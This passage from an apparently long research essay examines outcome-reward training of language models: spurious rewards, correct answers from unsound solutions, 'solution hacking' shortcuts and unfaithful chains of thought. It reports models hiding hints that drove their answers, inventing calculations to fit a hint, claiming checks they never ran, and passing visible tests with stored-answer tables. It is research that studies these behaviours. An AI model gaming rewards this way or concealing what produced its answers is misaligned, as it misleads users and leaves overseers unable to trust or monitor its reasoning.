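Any gains in accuracy described so far came from rewards that identified correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) also tried worse rewards, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Before training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong answer key raised it by 24.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4.

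A random reward cannot select for sound reasoning or any other property of a solution. Much of the gain seems to have come from a habit the model already had. In 65% of its solutions, it wrote a computer program and, because it couldn't run the program, predicted the output. It was right much more often when it did this. Training on random rewards raised that share to over 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training.

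On average, random rewards raise each solution's probability as often as they lower it, so it is still odd that they would strengthen any habit. Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's limit on the size of each change, which the theorem leaves out. GRPO stops pushing a token's probability once it has changed by a set percentage. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one round, but a token at 90% can rise to 100%. The limit therefore favours what the model already tends to write. When they removed it, the steady improvement disappeared, and scores rose or fell by chance.

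Other papers dispute parts of this account. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains but attributes much of them to the model adapting to the prompt format and recalling test questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise found large changes on benchmarks the model had probably seen and only marginal ones on a newer benchmark. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the limit mainly changes how widely the model spreads probability across tokens, and says its own training data probably did not overlap with the test questions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) emphasises the starting model and the information in the prompt, which can bring out useful behaviour that random updates sometimes reinforce. More than one of these explanations may be true.

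The effect of random rewards depends heavily on the model. These rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models on mathematics, and sometimes made them worse. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of logic task.

Accurate rewards clearly outperformed the others on the 2025 AIME, which was newer than all the models tested, and OLMo models made significant gains only with informative rewards. Unlike the other rewards, accurate ones led the Qwen model to write programs more often at first, then less often as its reasoning in words improved. Random rewards also raised scores, but Shao and colleagues say in the revised version of their paper that these gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". If a Qwen model's score rises by twenty points after training on correct answers, a researcher therefore needs to compare it with a run on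 random rewards before crediting the rise to better reasoning.

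## How often correct answers come from unsound solutions

Wen and colleagues' theorem shows whether training raises or lowers the share of sound solutions, but not how large that share is among a model's correct answers. Measuring that requires someone to read the solutions. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports an early count, based on reading a model's answers to 100 questions from MATH, the collection of competition-style problems behind MATH-500. It estimates that about 8% of the model's correct answers came from unsound solutions, with a rate under 5% for the easiest questions and 30% for the hardest.

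### Six kinds of false positive

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with an outcome reward and had it answer 170 competition questions four times each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of flaws found in solutions with correct answers. Four PhD students with strong backgrounds in mathematics then read the solutions and produced a revised list of six kinds of flaw.

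| Kind | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | 34 | Divides by x without checking that x is not 0, but the solution turns out to be x = 2 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Strikes out the 6s in 16/64 |
| Overgeneralisation | 21 | Checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares it true for every n |
| Miracle step | 21 | Solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and writes x = 73 on the next line |
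| Unverified assumption | 18 | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case with the largest area |
| Irrelevant error | 15 | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x |

These flaws differ a lot in seriousness. A teacher might take off one mark for dividing by x without checking that it is nonzero, but give very few marks to a solution with a miracle step. Any overall rate of false positives therefore depends on how strict the readers are, and the most common flaw here is among the milder ones.

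In one of the paper's examples of numerical coincidence, the model's reasoning was much further off. Each round reflects a point in the x-axis, shifts it up by 2, and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. The model counted each move as a full round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Its answer of (−7, −1) was still correct, because two rounds and six rounds both return any point to where it started.

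The answer format can also hide a mistake. Some competition questions ask for a probability as a fraction m/n but accept only the sum m + n as the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the correct probability is 7/22 and the solver gets 9/20, but both give a sum of 29.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had earlier sorted false positives into jumps in reasoning, logical errors, calculation errors and conceptual errors. These categories describe the mistake, while Mang and colleagues' list also describes why the final answer was still correct, which matters for training. A model that divides by x without checking that x is nonzero will get some other problem wrong by doing so, and the reward may then discourage the habit. But a model that jumps to a remembered answer will keep being rewarded as long as the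 same problems recur.

### Miracle steps and remembered answers

Mang and colleagues suspected that in a miracle step the model already has access to the answer and writes it down when the derivation fails. To test this, they made the model answer with no chain of thought and collected its top 64 candidate answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of false positive.

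Across all the problems, the figure ranged from 33% to 73%, depending on the benchmark. On the AIME, 64 different random guesses between 0 and 999 would include the right answer only 6.4% of the time, so the model has some information about the answer before it writes any reasoning.

The kind of information is harder to identify. The researchers think that memorised answers from the model's training text are a significant part of it, since guessing cannot account for the results and the problems are too hard for a model of this size to solve easily. They acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. For one AIME question whose answer is 809, the candidates included 807, 808 and 810, which suggests rough calculation at least as much as memory. The comparison between 83% and 63% is also unreliable, because the students labelled only 21 miracle steps and the difference may amount to about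 four problems.

### Selected and unselected problems

To see whether stronger models do the same thing, Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions and had people read one solution per question from each of four leading models of 2025. GPT-5 gave 29 correct answers, and 4 of them were false positives. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 8 false positives among 27 correct answers, Claude 4 Sonnet had 11 among 26, and o4-mini had 12 among 25. The o4-mini solutions were often so short that readers had trouble judging them.

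These rates are probably higher than they would be for questions in general, because the researchers used only questions that their own small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts but never with a sound solution. Every question was therefore already known to have an unsound route to the right answer. The samples are also small, so even for questions of this type, 4 out of 29 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 30%.

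The results do show that much stronger models can produce false positives on the same questions. The paper's appendix is more useful for estimating a general rate, because it covers the small model's correct answers without this selection. People judged 152 of those 403 answers (38%) unsound.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) gives a comparison of stronger models that is less affected by selection. Its 13 judges had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of choosing their country's team. They read solutions with correct final answers to problems from 2025 competitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar accuracy on final answers alone, but when an answer also needed a valid proof, Gemini lost only 8% of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%.

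### Rewarding the working

Mang and colleagues then tried to fix the problem through training. For each of about 9,000 training questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric, a ten-point marking scheme with criteria such as whether the solver checked the conditions for each operation and connected each step to the next. They trained a second small model to mark solutions against these rubrics and used its marks in place of the outcome reward.

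They measured the result with Verified Pass@1024, which, like Wen and colleagues' CoT-Pass@K, counts a correct answer only if a judge also accepts the reasoning. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. On the 2024 AIME, the model trained on outcomes scored 26.7% and the one trained on rubrics scored 62.6%. Ordinary pass@1024 also rose, from 57.9% to 83.9%, so the rubric-trained model was better at both reaching correct answers and justifying them.

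The solutions that people read suggest a smaller change in soundness:

| | Sound correct answers | Unsound correct answers | Share unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on outcomes | 251 | 152 | 38% |
| Trained on rubrics | 304 | 153 | 33% |

The rubric reward increased the number of sound solutions but did not change the number of unsound ones. It did seem to change the kinds of errors in them. By Gemini's count, miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, while irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, probably because longer solutions offer more chances for small mistakes. However, that count excludes solutions that Gemini had given full marks under the rubric, so it omits the flaws that this reward could not have detected.

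The Verified Pass@1024 scores also depend on the judge, Gemini. It rejected 93 of 555 solutions that human readers judged sound and accepted 9 of 304 that they judged unsound. Gemini is therefore strict on any single solution, but a question needs only one accepted attempt out of 1,024 to pass, so even a 3% rate of accepting unsound solutions can raise the scores. The researchers also say they cannot separate the benefit of using rubrics from the benefit of having a much stronger model write them.

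### Shortcuts on frontier problems

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied larger models and harder problems, and included physics and chemistry. They looked for what they call solution hacking, in which a model gets the correct answer but, at an essential step, uses a shortcut that does not establish the answer instead of the ability the problem tests.

They apply the definition by asking three questions about a solution. Did the shortcut replace a step that is central to the problem? Did it avoid the tested ability, rather than use it in an unusual way? Does the reasoning fail to establish the answer on its own, perhaps because it shows only that a guess fits some of the conditions? In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that the percentage matched, but didn't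 calculate the percentage for any other thallium salt.

Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions, one expert per solution, and found hacks in 35.2% of them. The researchers had deliberately included many suspicious solutions, so this is not a general rate. They used the labels to build an automatic judge, a majority vote of three leading models in which no model votes on its own solutions. The judge found 63 of the 103 expert-confirmed hacks (61%) and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions. It agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time, compared with about 65% for a judge that called every solution clean.

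The judge flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook and other easy problems, 28.3% on Olympiad-level problems and 37.4% on HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), a benchmark of very hard specialist questions. These are percentages of all answers, right and wrong, because the judge did not know which answers were correct. They are not false-positive rates, which by the formal definition cover only correct answers. Part of the rise comes from weaker models that the researchers included on the harder problems. With only the strongest current model of each family, the Olympiad and HLE figures fall to 16.1% and 26.3%.

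The results for each model, on the Olympiad-level and HLE problems together, separate the two kinds of percentage:

| Model | Correct answers | Hacks among all answers | Hacks among correct answers | Correct and not hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 22.0% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 12.3% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 22.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.7% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
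| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 44.0% | 14.1% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 20.9% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 20.5% | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 38.2% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 35.7% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 50.3% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 60.4% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the most correct answers, but Kimi-K3 and Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview rank above it when hacks don't count. Weaker models take more shortcuts overall, and newer versions within a family mostly take fewer. On a shared set of problems, the shortcut rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 and 3.1. Claude Opus's rate fell to 20.4% with version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% with 4.8.

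Ren and colleagues treat all their rates as lower bounds because the judge missed hacks more often than it wrongly flagged clean solutions. That follows only if hacks are common enough. When hacks are rare, the judge has few to miss and many clean solutions to flag by mistake. With the error rates given above, it would overstate any true rate below about 30%. But those error rates come from a sample with extra suspicious solutions. When the researchers corrected for this with an earlier version of the judge, the estimates for the three strongest models went up, in mathematics from 31% to about 37%. The reported rates for hard mathematics are therefore probably too low, but a figure like Gemini's 8.2% may not be.

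### The six primes

The paper's main example of a hack is a solution to a problem that gives a 32-digit number N, the product of six consecutive primes, and asks for the primes. The model estimated the sixth root of N, which is about 200,162. It tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 for primality, then multiplied runs of six primes until one gave N. Ren and colleagues say this meets all three of their conditions, since the model searched instead of using the intended number theory and verified only that the product matched.

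But a matching product is conclusive, because every whole number has exactly one factorisation into primes, so no other set of primes can multiply to N. The model also tested every odd number in the range, which ruled out any prime between the ones it had found. The reasoning establishes the answer, so the solution is not a hack under the third condition. The paper's guidelines accept candidate testing when the test is conclusive, as it is here.

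The solution would be unsound if the model had reported the tests without doing them. In another case, a model reported checking exhaustively that a number was prime, but the expert found that the number equals 23² × 1867. That solution is unsound because it contains a false statement, whatever method the problem's author had in mind.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, notes that the definition depends on a step's role rather than its technique, so the same enumeration can meet the definition in one solution and not in another. That is reasonable for a benchmark designed to test whether a model has a particular skill. But a solution can bypass the intended method and still be sound, and a user who needs the six primes has no reason to object to the search.

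This objection probably affects only a minority of the hacks. Numerical search and enumeration make up about 11% of the hacks that the paper sorts by type, and many of these searches stopped at the first answer that fitted. Most of the rest are formulas and answers, like the thallium salt, that the model guessed without adequate support. The sorting is rough, since an earlier version of the judge agreed with the experts on the type of hack less than half the time.

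A solution without hacks can also be unsound. Ren and colleagues ran a separate checker that looks only for wrong steps, and it flagged 53% of a sample of such solutions that reached the correct answer. Some of those flags may be mistakes, but a model can use the intended method and still make an error that doesn't change the answer.

The researchers also told three models to avoid shortcuts and either derive their answers properly or say that they couldn't. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts. On Olympiad-level mathematics, asking for proof that the answer was the only possible one raised the share of correct, shortcut-free answers from 51.9% to 56.2%.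 On the hardest problems, the models seem to have had few proper derivations to use instead of shortcuts.

### Why the share rises with difficulty

Bayes' rule explains why false positives should be more common on problems like these. In the theorem's notation, where p is the share of sound attempts and α and β are the success rates of sound and unsound ones,

P(sound | correct) = pα ÷ [pα + (1 − p)β]

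Suppose α is 0.9 and β is 0.1. On an easy problem, 80 of 100 attempts are sound. The right answer is reached by 72 of those and by 2 of the 20 unsound ones, so 97% of correct answers come from sound attempts. On a hard problem, only 10 of 100 attempts are sound. Nine of those reach the right answer, as do 9 of the 90 unsound ones, so only 50% of correct answers come from sound attempts. If 2 attempts in 100 are sound, the share is about 16%.

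Unsound attempts are no more likely to reach the correct answer on the hard problem than on the easy one, but there are more of them. Similarly, a good medical test gives mostly false alarms when the disease is rare. A model can therefore produce more false positives on harder problems without having learned new ways to reach correct answers through unsound reasoning.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence, in *ProcessBench*, that correct answers come from unsound solutions more often as problems get harder. They had at least three experts read each solution and kept only the solutions on which three agreed. Among solutions with correct answers from twelve open models, the share with a wrong step was 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets of Olympiad-level problems.

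Solution length explains little of this difference. Solutions averaged about five steps on the grade-school problems and about eight on the harder ones. At the grade-school rate of error per step, 5% or 6% of eight-step solutions would contain a wrong step, but 52% of the solutions to the harder problems did.

The formula also implies that factors other than difficulty matter. If β is very small, a correct answer is good evidence of a sound solution even when sound attempts are rare. This may be why Ren and colleagues found the fewest hacks on PHYBench, a set of hard physics problems. Its answers are formulas, which are much harder to find by guessing or searching than whole numbers. Mang and colleagues' human labels also include an exception to the trend with difficulty. For their two models together, 45% of correct answers were unsound on the AMC, compared with 41% on the AIME, a harder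 competition. The share was 14% on MATH and 53% on Olympiad problems.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found that false positives stayed at about 30% of correct answers during training, while a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose steadily. That share should fall if training makes sound attempts more common. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, saw soundness improve during their run. Both groups relied on language models as judges, so neither result is secure.

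On the hardest problems, training may mostly reward solutions from which the model can learn little. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) examines problems that a very small model initially solved less than 10% of the time. On about 30% of them, the model produced some correct answers during training but never got much better. Training on the same number of correct solutions from every problem did not close the gap between these problems and the others. The researchers often found incoherent or wrong steps in the solutions that reached correct answers to these problems. The weight updates from these solutions also had little in common with those from other problems, so what the model learned on other problems did not help it with these.

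## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

Counts of false positives measure whether the reasoning is sound, but not whether it is faithful, meaning that the written steps reflect what led to the answer. Reasoning can have either property without the other.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe a case where a model's written steps are valid but don't match how it reached its answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When asked how, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers traced the model's internal activity and found a different method. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used a memorised table to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, they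 gave 95. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of adding. Because the model wrote its explanation after answering, this case is weaker evidence than an unfaithful chain of thought would be.

Conversely, a false step in unsound reasoning can still affect the answer, as in an example from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the problem, 30% of a fictional population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the whole population own at least four. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's chain of thought and had the model continue from there. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

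People often assume faithfulness without testing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, had a language model classify 1,000 papers about chains of thought. About 22% relied on the chain as an account of what a model had computed, for instance to diagnose its errors.

Outcome rewards don't obviously favour faithful reasoning. According to Wen and colleagues' theorem, training reinforces properties that make a correct answer more likely, and honestly recording a bad method doesn't make the answer more accurate. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) compares the earlier steps that each step logically needs with the earlier steps that influence the model when it writes that step. If a step needs only step 2 but the model's choice of words also depends on step 1, the extra dependence counts as unfaithful. The unfaithful share of the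 total dependence had a weak or inconsistent relationship with whether the answer was correct. If that holds generally, training on outcomes should make reasoning more faithful on some tasks and less faithful on others.

### Early tests

Researchers test a chain of thought for properties that a faithful one should have. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) name three in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. A chain is necessary if changing it changes the answer, sufficient if a reader can determine the answer from it, and complete if it includes everything in the question that influenced the answer. A chain can have any of these properties without the others.

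In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer. They arranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons for whichever answer the model had picked.

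Lanham and colleagues tested necessity by cutting chains short and asking for the answer at once. On three sets of school science questions, the full chain changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time. On algebra word problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. They also replaced whole chains with rows of dots, which did not improve accuracy, so the model was not benefiting merely from extra time to compute. (The maze models that did well with irrelevant traces had trained on such traces, whereas this model had never trained on dots.)

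### What outcome training does to the chain

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured necessity and sufficiency before and after training. Their measure of necessity is the causal importance of reasoning, or CIR. Suppose that a chain has T tokens. The researchers cut it after the first k tokens, make the model answer, and record pₖ, the probability it gives to the answer it originally reached. They compare this with p_T, the probability after the whole chain, and average over all the cuts:

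CIR = (1 ÷ T) × [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For two probabilities a and b of the same event, it is

JS(a, b) = H((a + b) ÷ 2) − ½H(a) − ½H(b)

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) measures how uncertain a yes-or-no event is. If the model gives its eventual answer a 5% chance until halfway through the chain and a 95% chance from then on, each of the early cuts contributes about 0.71 with logarithms to base 2, and CIR is about 0.36. If it gives the answer 95% from the start, CIR is 0, and the chain made no difference.

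Their measure of sufficiency, SR, uses another language model as a reader. The researchers delete the answer from the chain and ask the reader to follow the steps and report what answer they reach, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. A vague chain scores 0 because the reader needs the question to reach an answer. Yu and colleagues call this a lenient test, since a chain can pass with steps missing. SR also does not measure soundness, because a chain of false steps can pass if it leads clearly to one answer.

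They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights, separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can grade. Training generally made the model more accurate, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks CIR ended below 0.1, which means that the model's answer was mostly fixed before it wrote any reasoning. These mixed results are roughly what one would expect from a reward that does not depend on faithfulness.

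Tasks that had high scores before training tended to have high scores afterward, especially for SR. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Where accuracy improved by less, SR fell on 63% of the tasks. On a task that requires applying a series of operations to a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its chains shrank to general plans that never worked out the intermediate grids. A Llama model trained on a number-placement puzzle ended up with a chain that read "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

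To test whether such chains helped at all, the researchers retrained the model to answer immediately. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, this model did about as well as the one that reasoned, scoring 5 points higher on average. On the other tasks, the model that reasoned scored 18 points higher.

Reasoning steps that don't affect the answer resemble the parts of successful theories that aren't needed for their predictions, such as Fresnel's aether. Selective realists don't believe in those parts. But Fresnel's theory without the aether still contains the mathematics of waves, which predicts the bright spot and which anyone can study. If the unneeded steps are removed from a chain with a CIR near 0, only the question and the answer remain. Whatever connects them is in the weights, so a reader who wants to trust only the parts that produce the answer can't find them in the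 text.

### Hints that models do not mention

A chain of thought can affect the answer and still leave out something important. Chen, Benton and colleagues studied this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding a hint to a question, such as "the answer is C". The models usually chose the hinted answer, though they would often have chosen another without the hint. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also cite other researchers' warning that hint tests can make models look less faithful than they are.

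Disclosure varies a lot between models and test designs, so no single figure for how often "reasoning models" disclose hints is likely to mean much. Jia and colleagues used graduate-level science questions and looked only at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Language-model judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases, while a 14-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%.

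Lindsey and colleagues traced how a hint affected the reasoning of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the model cannot calculate that cosine directly. The prompt added that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. It presented the 0.8 as a calculation, but internally it had divided the hinted 4 by 5 to get it. Suppressing the internal activity for "4" or for "divide by 5" made the model less likely to write 0.8, and changing the hint changed the result to match. When the problem needed the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, it calculated the root and ignored wrong hints.

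These are selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that it studies a simplified replacement for the model. They can show that a model sometimes invents a calculation to fit a hint, but not how often it does so.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines pairs of questions that should get opposite answers, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether it is shorter. In many of the unfaithful pairs, the model gave the same fact correctly for one question and incorrectly for the other, which suggests that it was already likely to give a particular answer and produced facts to fit it.

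Jia and colleagues tested how training on outcomes affects whether a model's reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, on arithmetic problems with an added line giving a Stanford professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. The reward depended only on the answer. Accuracy levelled off near 75%, as it would for a model that always copied the professor. The model followed wrong guesses more and more often, but its chains of thought seldom contained the guessed number. When the researchers altered the guess in either the question or the chain, the answer depended increasingly on the question and less on the chain.

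That task encourages copying, so another experiment by Jia and colleagues is more informative. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary mathematics problems without hints and added wrong hints only when testing it. Among the answers that followed a hint, the share that mentioned it fell during training. The reward could not have favoured concealing hints, because the training problems contained none. Jia and colleagues do not establish why the share fell.

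### Whether hard problems need written steps

One reply to these findings is that they come from problems a model can solve without writing anything. On a hard problem, the model has to store intermediate results, and it can do so in its chain of thought. It would then compute its answer through the written steps, and training on hard problems would have to improve those steps.

Yu and colleagues found support for this when they ran the same training on the hardest level of MATH. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The 45-point gain in accuracy is below the 50-point line in their main experiment, so that line probably reflects the 40 tasks used there rather than a general threshold. Lanham and colleagues likewise suspected that their model relied on its chain of thought for algebra because it scored only 28% without one, compared with 43% with one.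 But its answers to a set of logic questions also depended heavily on the chain, even though the chain improved accuracy there by only about one point. A model can evidently rely on its written steps without gaining much from them.

Wang and Zhu (2026) appear to find the opposite in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*. They report that 52% to 88% of a chain's tokens come after the answer is recoverable, meaning that at least six or seven of eight fresh continuations reach it. But each continuation can include new reasoning, so a model that usually solves a problem could pass this test with an almost empty chain. When they stopped Qwen3-32B a tenth of the way through its chain and demanded an immediate answer, it was right on 34% of problems, although 70% counted as recoverable. Asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, it gave 50 when forced to answer immediately, while all eight continuations reached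 the correct answer, −50.

Wang and Zhu conclude that the model already has the answer and that asking for it disrupts the process. If so, tests that cut the chain short, including CIR, exaggerate how much the model needs the rest of the chain. It seems at least as likely that the model still needed the steps it hadn't written. Continuations became reliable after 13% of the chain on the easiest MATH problems and after 63% on the hardest, which fits the idea that written steps matter more as problems get harder.

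How hard a problem is depends on the model and its training. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of their tasks, presumably because they could do more without writing it out. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) shows the effect of training on an assistant that follows a group conversation and must decide at each point whether to speak. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B chose to speak nearly every time. With it, the model made usable decisions, and a classifier that read the model's internal activity from before the reasoning began could barely predict them, so the model was not defending a choice it had already made. After the researchers trained it to give only the decision, it did better without reasoning than it had previously done with it.

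The reply therefore supports the claim that the written steps are necessary, at least when a model cannot yet do the task internally. It gives much less support to the claim that they are complete. Claude 3.5 Haiku reported the square root faithfully because it could calculate it, but made up a cosine that it couldn't calculate. On hard problems, a model has more to gain from using its written steps, but also more to gain from relying on a hint or a remembered answer when those steps fail.

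### Training for faithfulness

If outcome rewards don't depend on faithfulness, developers can try to train for it separately. Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. For the first, they chose eight tasks where both scores had ended near zero. They used a stronger model, o3-mini, to write explanations like those a teacher might give a student. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the explanations, without the final answers, before the usual reinforcement learning.

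| Explanations imitated | CIR after training | SR after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% with no explanations to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Even a handful of examples had an effect, probably because the model had rarely written usable steps for these tasks before, so reinforcement learning had little to strengthen. But the explanations also contained methods for solving the problems, so the gain is not evidence that faithfulness itself makes a model more accurate.

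Their other remedy needs no stronger model to write explanations. It adds one of the measures to the reward:

reward = outcome reward + SR, or reward = outcome reward + CIR

Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its SR score by copying the question into its chain, so the researchers also scored the chains after removing any restatement of the question, and the improvement remained. On tasks the model could almost never solve, the extra reward did not reliably improve accuracy.

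Jia and colleagues kept the reward the same but changed how the model learns from it. Training normally uses the question, the chain and the answer to calculate how to adjust the weights. Their most consistent method uses only the chain, which makes it harder for training to strengthen a direct route from question to answer. With this change, the model trained on ordinary mathematics still followed wrong hints about as often, but when it did, the hint appeared in the chain about 90% of the time. In a programming task, models still passed visible tests by using tables of stored answers, but they now usually wrote about doing so. The answers are no better, but anyone monitoring the model is much better off when the shortcut is visible.

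In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) try to reduce the text a model writes after it has settled on its answer. They stopped each chain of reasoning after every step, asked the model for an answer, and labelled everything after the first correct one "theater". They then trained a small classifier to recognise such steps from the internal activity of a frozen copy of the model. During the model's training, attempts with too much theater received no reward. On programming problems, the share of solutions that the classifier flagged fell from 26.7% to 7.6%, and a separate judge without access to the classifier rated 73% of solutions faithful, up from 49%. Penalising length alone raised the flagged share to 37.4%.

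The final model solved 18.3% of 131 test problems, compared with 21.4% after ordinary training. The difference is only four problems, which is weak evidence of a real drop in accuracy. A more basic limitation is that a chain of reasoning without padding can still omit what produced the answer. The labels also treat checking a correct answer as theater, although the same habit could catch a mistake on another problem.

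Mendi and Bent's attempt failed in an instructive way. They rewarded the model for deciding correctly when to speak, with a bonus if its own reasoning had made a difference:

reward = 1 + 0.3d for a correct decision, and 0 for a wrong one

Here d is 1 if finishing the chain led to a different decision from cutting it short, and 0 otherwise. The bonus did not measurably improve faithfulness, and even the dependence it rewarded did not increase.

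The researchers traced the problem to how the model behaves when reasoning is removed. Replacing the missing part of the chain with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions than cutting the chain had. Any disruption pushed the model back towards speaking almost every time. A model could therefore earn the bonus by depending on the presence of reasoning, whatever it contained. The content had a modest effect, since keeping the first half of the real chain brought decisions closer to the original ones than filler did.

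The same weakness could affect Yu and colleagues' CIR reward, which also compares a full chain with a shortened one and has no filler control. Their results provide some evidence against this. SR rose along with CIR, and the chains came to contain more concrete steps and calculations, which would have been unnecessary if the model needed only some text in that position. Repeating the measurement with filler in place of the missing steps would show how much of the improvement depends on the chains' content.

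## Whether success on new cases shows a correct model of the world

Soundness and faithfulness are properties of what a model writes. A model may also have an internal picture of its subject, which can be accurate or inaccurate. The usual evidence that this picture is accurate is that the model gets new cases right. The strength of this evidence depends on how new the cases are and on what else could have produced the same answers.

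### Prediction and accommodation

In 2003, the philosopher Roger White distinguished two ways a theory can fit a fact. In both, the fact follows from the theory. The theory accommodates the fact if someone constructed it to yield that fact, and predicts the fact otherwise. Prediction in this sense is much like a novel success in Musgrave's sense. It does not matter when the fact was discovered. According to Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, people often count the slow turning of Mercury's orbit as a prediction of general relativity, even though astronomers already knew about it, because it seems to have played no part in constructing the theory.

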